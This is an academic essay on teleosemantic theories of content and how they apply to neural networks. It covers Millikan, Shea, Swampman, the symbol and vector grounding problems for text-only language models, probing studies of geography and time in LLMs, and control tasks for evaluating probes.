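Paul Pietroski uses imaginary creatures called kimus to argue against Millikan. A mutation gives kimus a brain state that red things produce and that they enjoy, so they climb hills to see the red sunlight. Climbing happens to keep them away from the snorfs, which hunt kimus in the valleys, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's view, the state represents the absence of snorfs, though a living kimu might not recognise a snorf if it met one. Pietroski objects that a kimu would readily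 walk into a crowd of snorfs to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts that the state represents the absence of snorfs, and Shea says we should give little weight to intuitions about such simple creatures.

I think Neander's account of content is better suited to explaining how a frog picks out its prey, and Millikan's to explaining why the frog starves in a pond full of pellets.

### Which improvement would help?

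Shea defines a system's task function as an outcome that the system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions. Natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival must also have stabilised that outcome, or somebody must have designed the system to produce it. On his account, a state's content is the condition whose correlation with the state most directly explains how the system succeeds at the task.

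The frog's task is to catch flies. The signal's correlation with a pattern on the retina helps explain how frogs do this, but only when combined with the fact that the pattern correlates with flies. The signal's correlation with flies explains it directly, so the signal represents flies rather than the retinal pattern.

Shea's rough test for structural matches also works for correlations. The best candidate is the correlation that would most improve performance if it were stronger. Suppose the horse detector opens the gate of a stable, and training adjusted it to let in horses and keep out everything else. Strengthening its correlation with horses would keep out the 10 cows. Its correlations with "horse or cow at night" and with the outline are already perfect, so neither can be improved. The detector therefore represents horses, and it was wrong 10 times. If the stable were a shelter for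 any large animal caught outside at night, letting in the cows would not be a failure, and the same firing would have a different content.

This seems to be the best of the repairs, because it handles both problems with one test and explains why the answer matters. It still leaves some vagueness, since Shea accepts that nothing in the frog decides between "fly" and "flying nutritious object". Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, argues that function theories can accept several candidate contents for one state, as long as content still sets a standard for error, makes sense of behaviour and indicates how things are. That is reasonable where the candidates agree about which cases are errors. It is less convincing in the greenhouse case, where "the air is hot" and "the reading is high" disagree about whether the state is mistaken on the afternoon that matters.

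### Swampman

If content depends on history, something without a history has no content. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, walks and talks like Davidson and fools his friends. On the standard function view, Swampman has no beliefs or perceptions because no history of selection gave his brain states a function, but most people find this hard to accept.

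Some defenders of the function view reply that the intuition is wrong. In 1700 people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but such water is impossible, and a Swampman with thoughts may be impossible in the same way. David Papineau answers instead that the function view describes what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Critics doubt that a theory can say what representation consists in while allowing that it might have consisted in something else.

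Shea accepts the result for simple systems but argues that it is less strange than it looks. He imagines two machines that form by accident. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches slightly to one side and deflects them. Without a history, it is hard to see why Misser is failing to catch objects rather than succeeding at deflecting them. If an accident turned Catcher into a copy of Misser, its present behaviour would not show that it had gone wrong. Once Catcher has learned from some catches, there is a reason to call its later misses failures. A swamp machine that learns would therefore soon have states with content. Shea leaves open whether a conscious Swampman would have thoughts from the start.

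In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Abram Demski brought the function view to readers interested in AI by replacing biological function with optimisation. On his account, a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. He likes this partly because it explains why a map is about a territory and not the reverse. The mutual information between them is the same in both directions, but the mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the territory.

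Demski also rejects the idea that a symbol means whatever it fits best. A blindfolded man in Paris who believes he is in London may have a detailed but entirely wrong picture of the streets around him. His beliefs are still about those streets, even though they fit them badly.

A reader, James Diacoumis, objected that nothing had optimised Swampman's thoughts. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman* (2025), Demski replied by distinguishing two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if a past process selected it, and structurally optimised if supposing that it serves a purpose helps predict what it is like. Swampman is only structurally optimised, and so is a patch of gas whose atoms happen to drift into the shape "1+1=2". Anyone who grants Swampman thoughts because he is structurally optimised must also grant that the gas means something.

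Demski treats this as a choice between definitions. He could accept that Swampman's first thoughts mean nothing, since Swampman's brain would soon start optimising them. Diacoumis wants to include Swampman and exclude the gas, because Swampman has parts that produce signals and parts that use them, while the gas has neither. But he admits that without a history, it may be unclear which of several parts using a signal determines its content.

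A copied AI model is not a Swampman, because its weights result from the original's training. The closest case would be a network whose randomly chosen weights happened to match those of a trained network, which is too unlikely to matter in practice.

### What does training select for?

John Wentworth and Steve Petersen (2025), in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, apply these arguments to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers often look for an internal state that is active if and only if, say, a horse is present. If the network sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse, the state that represents horses will fail this test and seem to have several unrelated meanings, even though the network is only making occasional mistakes. They argue that to tell the difference, researchers need to know both what the state responds to and what training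 optimised it for. Wentworth isn't sure this is the right solution, but he says it addresses a problem that correlations alone do not.

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. At each step, every weight *w* changes to

*w* − η × ∂L/∂*w*,

where L is the loss, η is a small positive number, and ∂L/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss rises as *w* increases. A weight that made the outputs worse therefore shrinks or grows until it does less harm. This is a kind of selection, though it acts on one network many times rather than on a population.

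Training favours different outputs depending on how people score them. Suppose an image classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that a picture of a cow at night shows a horse. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the assigned label. If that label is "no horse", the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, and training lowers the 0.9. If the labeller also mistook the cow for a horse, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, and training raises the 0.9. When every labeller mistakes cows at night for horses, training selects for "horse or cow at night", or for "what labellers call a horse".

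An error built into the training signal thus doesn't count as an error by the standard that training sets. Mendelovici (2016) raises this as a general objection to function views in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*. If nothing is really coloured, our experiences of colour are always wrong, but in the same useful way each time. Function views can't count these experiences as wrong, because on these views they represent whatever our ancestors' experiences usefully tracked. Marc Artiga agrees that function views have this consequence but denies that it is a problem.

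For a classifier, people's intentions offer a partial answer. The labellers were trying to mark horses and the designers wanted a horse detector, so the network can be wrong by their standard. But Shea sets design aside when explaining where content first comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content. Petersen makes a similar point about language models. If a model writes that the earth is flat, readers can call it wrong in the way an encyclopedia can be wrong, even though it may have done well at predicting the next word.

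### Does selection reach the parts?

A loss function scores a network's whole output, much as evolution selects whole animals. One respondent to Wentworth and Petersen doubts that training puts pressure on any particular part of the network to be a horse detector. A network could recognise everything perfectly with parts that each respond to a mix such as "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", provided it had enough of them in a suitable arrangement.

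The formula above does reach every weight, but it adjusts each one in the light of what all the others are doing. Suppose that unit A fires at horses and at cows at night, that unit B fires at horns, and that the gate opens only when A fires and B doesn't:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 horses | fires | silent | opens |
| 10 cows at night | fires | fires | stays shut |

The network makes no mistakes, so making unit A fire only at horses wouldn't improve its performance. By Shea's test, A therefore doesn't represent horses, although a researcher who labelled it "horse" would count 10 errors. The disjunction that looked absurd as the content of a lone detector is sensible as the content of this unit. Selection does give functions to individual parts of a network, but a part's function may have no simple name.

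Another reply is that what looks like the network's error may be the researcher's. If the state a researcher has found is active for raccoons as well as cats, the model may confuse the two, which would be misrepresentation, or the method may have found a slightly wrong state, which would be mismeasurement of the model.

### Judging a state by its predictions

In the most serious alternative in the discussion, which doesn't rely on history, firing at a cow is a mistake if and only if it leads the system to make bad predictions. If someone expects a flashlight to show a horse and then sees a cow, they were wrong. But if they expected brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, they may really have meant "horse or cow at night". Another commenter went further and suggested that beliefs are only ever about future observations, which Wentworth called much closer to his own view.

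Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, similarly argue that a state represents something only if the system could discover that it had applied the state wrongly. Someone who mistakes sugar for salt expects it to taste salty and can discover the error by tasting it. A simple network that labels a young face "old" because of painted wrinkles has no such expectations. In their view, it has correctly detected wrinkles and made no mistake from its own perspective. They object to explaining representation by a state's evolutionary history because that history lies outside the system and so can't affect what the system does now.

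This account has the advantage of allowing Swampman to be wrong as soon as he expects something. It also gives researchers something to test without reconstructing a training run, and it distinguishes systems that can notice their errors from those that can't.

As an account of content, though, it assumes part of what it needs to explain. The prediction "brown fur" is false of a black-and-white cow only if it is about fur. If it is about the next camera image, a picture of a brown horse held in front of the lens would make it true. Restricting predictions to the system's own inputs, which it can check directly, brings back the distance problem. The history also matters more than Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya suggest, because it explains why frogs have a mechanism that sends the tongue towards flies, even though it doesn't move the tongue itself.

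A different commenter proposed looking at future selection. If no ancestor ever met a cow at night, past selection never penalised confusing one with a horse. But if a friend says, "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns," and the person stops making the mistake, later selection has acted against the earlier response. Shea rejects such forward-looking functions. Almost any behaviour would be rewarded in some possible future, and a reward that hasn't happened yet can't explain why the system behaves as it does now. Past selection can also explain more than the commenter allows. If the response was useful because of horses, then horses explain why it persisted, whether or not any cows were around.

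### Who is right about the greenhouse?

The owner says the controller is wrong about the air, while the technician says it is right about the reading. On the function view, which of them is correct depends on how the network got its weights.

Suppose the controller's thermometer read above 28 on 100 occasions during training, 90 times because the air was hot and 10 times because the sun was on the bulb. If training scored the controller against a shaded thermometer, opening the vents every time would produce 10 mistakes and keeping them shut would produce 90. If training scored it against the controller's own thermometer, opening them every time would produce none. Unless the readings distinguish the sunlit cases from the others, opening the vents above 28 is the best rule under both scoring methods, and training can end with the same weights.

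The state's content would still differ between the two cases. In the first, the network kept its rule because the rule usually cooled hot air, so its state is false on the sunny afternoon. In the second, opening the vents in the sun counted as a success during training, so by that standard the state is about the reading and is correct. It is mistaken about the air only by the standard of the owner, who installed the controller to keep the greenhouse cool. We could tell these cases apart only from the training records.

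If training penalised the controller for opening its vents when the air was cool, the owner is right that its state is mistaken, though not that it is wrong by ten degrees. The vents respond only to whether the second unit is above zero, so nothing in the controller uses the difference between 33 and 34 degrees. The state represents something like "the air is too hot", perhaps combined with an instruction to open the vents. If the air were at 30 degrees and the sunlit thermometer read 40, the state would be true despite the bad reading. A probe can recover the temperature from the first unit to within half a degree, but that unit has no effect on the vents and so represents nothing to the controller.

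Shea might say that the whole device is too simple to represent anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doesn't think a plant has representations if it closes its flowers only in response to temperature, but he would if it also responded to light. A controller with a light sensor would be a better candidate for having representations, and would also be less likely to make the mistake.

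On Shea's account, a state can be false even when, as the technician rightly says, nothing in the network is broken. The task was to cool hot air, and doing that depends on the sun staying off the thermometer as well as on the network.

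## Can a model trained only on text represent more than text?

A large language model trained only on text has no sensors, unlike the greenhouse controller, which has a thermometer. In the main stage of its training, called pre-training, the model receives part of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Such a model can often answer questions about uranium correctly. Are its internal states about uranium, or only about how people use the word "uranium"?

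### A dictionary and an octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He gave the example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters she looks up is defined by more characters, so she never reaches anything else. Harnad argued that the symbols in the AI programs of the time were likewise connected only to other symbols, and had meaning only for the people who interpreted them.

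Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways. Its replies may sound sensible, but it has never come across a coconut, and nothing in the signals seems to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts.

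The two arguments need different premises. Harnad's requires that some words get their meaning from the speaker's own ability to recognise and handle things, rather than from other words. Bender and Koller's requires that the form of language, such as which signals follow which, doesn't reveal what speakers use it to convey. Only their argument depends on how much anyone could learn from patterns in text.

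Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. It therefore retells the story with an octopus that is never detected, which leaves only the question of whether its flawless replies are about anything.

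### Why reference is the kind of grounding that matters

Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and not with the discrete symbols that Harnad had in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same problem arises anyway, and call it the vector grounding problem. Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for five different things:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | An example with "dog" |
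|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | The word and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and stored sights, sounds or movements | The word and an image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | Two people making sure they mean the same thing by "dog" |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | The word and a database of facts about dogs |

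Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. The other four kinds connect it to more representations, which need grounding themselves. Relational grounding also has a problem closely related to Newman's objection. Endlessly many networks of words could be consistent, so consistency doesn't identify the one that fits our world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to challenge the common expectation that sensory data would solve the problem. Implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect "dog" with barking and fur much better than any language model does, but like a language model, it would still be learning from records of other creatures' contact with the world.

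### Testimony and feedback

On their account, an internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and a process of learning or selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

Language models get their information from the people who wrote their training text. What people write depends on what they see and do, so form and meaning aren't as separate as the octopus story suggests. Even word order can reflect the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they heard or read about it from others, who may have learned about it the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in this chain of testimony.

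The function is harder to find, because pre-training rewards only the prediction of tokens. If a false sentence is the most probable continuation, pre-training favours the false sentence. Coelho Mollo and Millière look instead to a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works as follows:

1. Developers collect prompts, including factual questions, and the model generates several answers to each.
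2. People rank the answers by criteria such as truthfulness and harmlessness.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings.
4. The training procedure adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so this training gives the model the function of producing true statements. Internal states that serve this function can then misrepresent. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt can set a temporary standard of the same kind. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 a prompt that paired some colour names with amounts of red, green and blue, and then had it supply the amounts for other names. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue more confidently, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, that language models meet the main conditions of informational, structural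 and function-based theories.

A weakness of the appeal to feedback is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". That answer would be correct by the standard set in training, as "horse" was when the labellers mistook cows for horses. But some feedback doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs in this way. For example, a computer can run a program that a model has written and reward the model if the program works, so the reward depends on what the program does.

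### Must the model touch the world itself?

In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad accepts that most words get their meaning indirectly, through other words. He and his colleagues found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the rest in a dictionary. But those 1,000 words need direct grounding, which he thinks testimony can't provide. Blind people can learn about colour from sighted people because they have already connected enough other words with things they touch and hear. A text-only model has no words connected to things in this way. Harnad would be ready to believe that a robot meant what it said if it could recognise and handle the things its words refer to, on the scale of a human life.

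Harnad also complains that Coelho Mollo and Millière address a different problem from the one he posed, and he seems to be right. He asks what it would take for words to mean something to the model, whereas they ask whether its internal states have content and explicitly set understanding aside. His dictionary result supports the premise that chains of definitions have to end outside language, but it doesn't show that those chains have to end inside the same system rather than in the people who wrote the text.

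In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (issue dated 2023, published 2026) argues that human raters' contact with the world can't substitute for the system's own. A frog that misjudges flies goes hungry, so the animal that represents the fly also suffers the consequences of getting it wrong. A language model receives only a score for a piece of text from raters who are in contact with the world, so its connection to the world is derived from theirs.

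He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's signal is coupled to the fly, so it stops if the fly leaves. Fires are among the distant causes of a language model's weights, because people who had seen fires wrote about them, but lighting or putting out a fire now changes nothing in the model. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. "Outside" soon means a deadly vacuum to them, while the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. Its associations start to change only after someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

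The argument from borrowing is not convincing. The greenhouse controller also had no access to the shaded thermometer used to score it in training, but that thermometer still made the controller's state about the air. Raters could do the same for a language model. Cojocariu compares the model to a map drawn from other maps by someone who never visited the terrain, but such a map still represents the terrain and can be wrong about a river.

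The difference in coupling matters more. The controller's own thermometer measured today's air, but the language model's weights reflect only what people wrote before training ended. This limits what the model can represent, especially about its present surroundings, though it may still represent things outside text. The settlers could also give the model a current link to its surroundings by typing a description of Mars into the prompt.

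### Words that refer because speakers' words do

A quicker way to connect a model's output with the world is to look at where its words come from. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends largely on its history and on other speakers, and only partly on what the person using it knows. In one of Kripke's examples, a man who can say only that Feynman was "a physicist or something" still refers to Feynman, because he got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Feynman. The names that a language model prints come from the same chains. When it prints "Warsaw", the word refers to Warsaw because it does in the text the model learned from.

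This is plausible for the words a model prints, but less so for its internal states. A photocopier can also print "Warsaw", and the copy refers to Warsaw although no state of the photocopier represents the city. A model could therefore write meaningful sentences about Warsaw even if its internal states represented only patterns of words. Kripke also required that people who learn a name intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from, and whether language models intend anything is disputed.

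### Colours, places and dates

Two early findings seemed to show that language models represent more than such patterns. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues of three models trained on text: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They gave the models prompts containing colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and recorded the activations. They then compared these with the colours' coordinates in CIELAB, a three-dimensional system in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant on both of the methods they used.

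In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark probed Meta's pretrained Llama-2 models. They fed in the names of places and historical figures and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted linear probes, which predict a number from a weighted sum of activations, and tested them on names left out of the fitting. One of their six datasets covered 39,585 places around the world, and another covered 37,539 historical figures.

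They scored the probes with R², which compares a probe's errors with those of someone who gives every item the average value:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *y* is the true value, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For the coordinates of places, the Llama-2 probes scored between 0.88 and 0.91. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned "the basic ingredients of a world model".

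Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of this a far simpler method, static word vectors, could achieve on the same places and people. Static word vectors give each word a single list of numbers, based on which other words appear near it, and the list is the same in every context. Barenholtz represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words. Probes on these averages scored 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

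The language models did better, but mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. That alone can produce a high R². Suppose one country has towns at 0 and 20 km along a road, and another has towns at 100 and 120 km. A probe that uses only the country will predict 10 km for both towns in the first and 110 km for both in the second. Its squared errors add up to 400, against 10,400 for predicting the average of 60 km every time, so its R² is 0.96, even though it doesn't order the towns within either country. When Barenholtz removed the differences between countries and between centuries, none of the methods ordered the remaining items well.

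Averaged word vectors also can't distinguish places that share a name. When Barenholtz switched to static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, they matched Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, at predicting coordinates and the smallest Llama-2 model at predicting year of death.

Longitude forms a loop, so places at 179° east and 179° west are only 2° apart in longitude. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) looked for this loop in another model's vectors for populated places. In one test, the recovered order correlated with the true order at 0.93, so the vectors may reflect the loop. But Barenholtz's main point applies here too, because recovering geography from a model's states doesn't show whether they represent places or associations between words.

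### The world, or the way people write about it?

Williams had already proposed that a model's states might match the world as a side effect. If the states match the statistics of language, and those statistics match the world, then the states will match the world too, even if the model uses only their match with language.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) supports this explanation with a mathematical result about word vectors. How often two place names appear together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and the same is true of words for times. This is enough to produce maps shaped like curved sheets, circles for the months, and curved lines for historical dates. The predictions also held in larger language models.

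Suppose three towns lie along a road. Writers mention Ashby and Burton together 100 times, Burton and Corby 100 times, and Ashby and Corby 40 times. A model that places words closer together when they appear together more often will put Burton in the middle. It needs no concept of a road to do this, and the counts don't determine whether Ashby or Corby is further east. But the counts came out this way because of where the towns are, so both language and geography shape the model's arrangement. The alternative to the model representing geography is that it represents the language that geography shaped.

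Like Shea, Williams argues that a match between a model's internal states and the world makes those states represent the world only if the model exploits the match. This means the model's success must depend on how well its states match the world, not just on how well they match something else.

That requirement seems to rule out text-only models, since all their tasks involve text. Williams replies that success at a task involving text can still depend on the world. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" correctly predicts what people write but gives the wrong answer to the question. Williams decides which standard of success applies by looking at the model's training history, much as Shea does for his task functions. A model with only pre-training succeeds by producing probable text, but after feedback that rewards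 truth, success can mean giving a true answer.

Even a model with only pre-training might use a correspondence between its representations and the world. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the actual capitals and then alter them. It could instead rely on which words tend to appear together. Knowing the model's overall task isn't enough to tell which mechanism it uses.

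Williams therefore suggests an experiment using cases like Australia, whose capital is Canberra but whose name probably appears more often alongside "Sydney". Researchers could adjust a model's states to better match the actual capitals, separately adjust them to better match the word statistics, and compare the gains. A larger gain from the first change would be evidence that the model uses the match between its states and the world. The gain would have to be in predicting text for a model with only pre-training, and in giving true answers for a model trained on feedback.

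### Does the model use the map?

Nobody seems to have made exactly this comparison, but several experiments test parts of it. In 2024 Merullo and colleagues found that language models answer some questions about capitals by adding a particular vector to their internal state. Williams describes how the team extracted the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it when the model would otherwise have answered "China". The model answered "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and often raised the right city's ranking without making it the top answer. This is evidence that later processing responds to relations between internal states, but it doesn't establish whether the relation is between countries and their capitals or between the words for them.

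Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the match itself. They trained probes for latitude and longitude on two language models, then pushed the models' states towards or away from the values that the probes associated with a city's true location. Pushing them away clearly reduced the models' accuracy at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams objects that both models had only pre-training, so on his account the test should have measured how probable their answers were, not how true. His other reservation is that Chen and colleagues didn't try the same intervention with word statistics.

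In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers found directions in a model's states that corresponded to the positions of objects. They edited these states and asked the model where an object was, to see whether its answer matched the edited position. They tested 100 samples for each spatial relation, such as "left of" or "above", and concluded that the model used the representation. This is good evidence, but an edit that only made the word "left" more likely could have had the same effect.

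A model can also use its internal representations inconsistently. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that interventions in a model's middle layers reliably moved its answers towards a different path through space. But probes for the spatial variables reached an R² of only about 0.4 at best, the spatial information affected the model's decisions only weakly, and different spatial tasks relied on largely different features. The model therefore doesn't seem to rely on a single map whenever a task involves space.

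A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses the information the probe recovers. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe recovered the latitude and longitude of Manhattan intersections from a trained model with an R² of 0.988, but says this doesn't show that the model uses those coordinates. Its evidence that the model uses spatial information comes from a separate experiment.

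### Text as a record of other people's measurements

Defenders of the measurement view can treat text as a record of other people's measurements. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of gardeners' diaries, and one entry reads "34 in the greenhouse at noon". A thermometer responded to the temperature in the greenhouse, a gardener wrote down the reading, and training on the entry changed the model's weights. Each step depended on the one before it.

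The limit on what computation can recover from a sensor applies to this whole chain. If nothing the gardeners wrote depended on the moisture of their soil, no amount of training on the diaries will reveal it. The diaries are also a biased sample. Gardeners write about frosts and heatwaves and skip ordinary mornings, so a model that treated the entries as typical would expect too much extreme weather. Gardeners also copy one another's mistakes, and a thousand diaries that agree because of copying are no better evidence than one reading.

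But text can improve on raw readings by including the writer's corrections. A gardener might write, "It said 34, but the sun was on it." She has corrected the reading using what she knows about thermometers, so in Tal's terms she reports something closer to a measurement outcome than a bare indication. The greenhouse controller received only the number 34, but a model trained on such entries can also learn how thermometers go wrong.

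Williams is cautious about indirect links of this kind because people often write about things that aren't nearby, including past and future events and places that don't exist. The word "coconut" is therefore poor evidence that there is a coconut beside the writer. This is a serious problem if an internal state is supposed to represent what is happening around a speaker, but it matters less for lasting facts. The sentence "Coconuts grow on palms" carries information about coconuts wherever it was written, and the findings about cities and dates concern facts of this sort.

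The proposal therefore links text-only models to the world, but it doesn't determine what their states represent. The chain runs from the air through the thermometer and the gardener's belief to the words in her diary, and a state could be about any of them. This is the problem of distance again, with more links in the chain. Pre-training alone gives a reason to say that the state is about the words, because it rewards predicting them. If the model also gets feedback that depends on the actual temperature, that gives a reason to say that the state is about the air instead.

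### Images, tools and bodies

Adding images to the training data doesn't automatically ground a model's representations in the world. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures with captions. Its training moved the vector for each picture closer to the vector for its own caption and away from the vectors for other captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this connects words with pictures without giving the model any function that depends on the world beyond them. CLIP succeeds when it matches a picture with the caption that came with it, even if that caption misdescribes what was photographed.

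Giving a language model a robot body doesn't automatically ground its representations in the world either. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot can carry out. The developers didn't train the language model on the results of the robot's actions, so it stays the same if the robot drops the apple. By contrast, Hill and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a virtual room. When the agent looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The objects then changed places, and the agent got a reward if it picked up the dax when told to. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's internal states refer to objects in the virtual room.

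Their later post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, adds that newer robots are closer to this agent than to SayCan. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series learn from images, language, the robot's joint positions, and movement sequences. Some of their internal states persist through training because they help the robot choose actions that work. Such a robot has both a current link to its surroundings and a training history tied to acting on them. The strength of that tie depends on how the robot is trained. A robot that learns only by copying recorded movements is scored on how closely it matches the recording, whether or not the cup ends up on the shelf.

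In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) propose treating grounding as a matter of degree and checking several things separately. For example, if someone tells a kitchen robot, "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl", we can check whether it interprets the sentence as the speaker meant it, whether success at such tasks shaped its internal states, whether it still understands if there is a typo or the light is dim, and whether it can also handle "behind the bowl". They find that language models do fairly well on linguistic tasks, but that without interaction with the world, their internal states have not been selected for success at tasks in it.

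This seems to contradict Coelho Mollo and Millière's claims about human feedback, but the two pairs of writers may have different tasks in mind. Feedback can select for true answers about mugs without selecting for anything that would help a robot pick one up.

Tools supply some of the coupling that Cojocariu found missing. If the greenhouse's owner lets a language model query the thermometer, the current reading enters its prompt as text, and that reading changes when the air temperature does. On the sunny afternoon, the model receives the same 34 as the controller did, but if it has learned from the diaries, its output can flag that the sun may be on the bulb.

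Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, a planning component or the whole loop that includes the tool. They suggest that different parts may get content in different ways. The language model's states could then be about greenhouses in general because of its training, while a state about this particular greenhouse would belong to the model and the thermometer together.

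## How can an outsider find out what an internal state represents?

An outsider sees a model's internal states only as lists of numbers and has to infer what they represent, regardless of what gives them their content. A readout is any procedure for making this inference. It measures the system, and it raises a coordination problem much like the one early thermometer makers faced.

Suppose the greenhouse engineer wants a probe that turns the two units' activations into a temperature. To train it, she needs examples of internal states already labelled with temperatures. She can't read the labels off the states without a working probe, so she has to choose a thermometer. Labels from the controller's own thermometer would give her a probe for that thermometer's reading, and labels from a shaded one would give her a probe for the air temperature. On ordinary days above 20 °C, both probes would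 add 20 to the first unit's activation. Because she chose the labels, a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the controller's states represent the temperature she labelled them with.

### Training a probe

In a common use of probes, researchers record a language model's activations at each word of a sentence and train a probe to predict the word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. A linear probe computes

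probabilities = softmax(A*h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations for one word. A contains a row of weights for each possible label, and each row gives a weighted sum of the activations. Adding the constants in *b* gives one score per label. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that scores of 2, 0 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Training adjusts A and *b* to make the correct labels more probable, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences.

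Even if the probe labels 97% of the words correctly, the model might not represent parts of speech. The activations might only identify each word, while the probe has memorised that "dog" is usually a noun. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so "dog" might be tag 17 wherever it appeared. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them.

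Hewitt and Liang subtracted the accuracy on random tags from the accuracy on real ones, and called the difference selectivity. They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

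The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

But selectivity depends on the model as well as the probe, because a probe can memorise a tag for "dog" only if the activations allow it to recognise "dog". *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look less selective than its rivals even though another test had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has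 the activations, which is longer when the probe has to memorise a lot.

Control tasks are still a standard baseline in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and they can give very clear results. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes that predicted whether a count was odd or even were right at least 99.97% of the time, while control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. But a control task doesn't check whether the researcher chose the right labels. In the greenhouse, the probes for the air temperature and for the reading would both easily beat a probe for random temperatures.

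### Swapping states between runs

A probe's success also doesn't show that the system uses the information. Researchers test this by changing the internal state and observing the effect, and many interpret the results using causal abstraction. In this framework, a network carries out an algorithm if the two respond the same way to corresponding changes.

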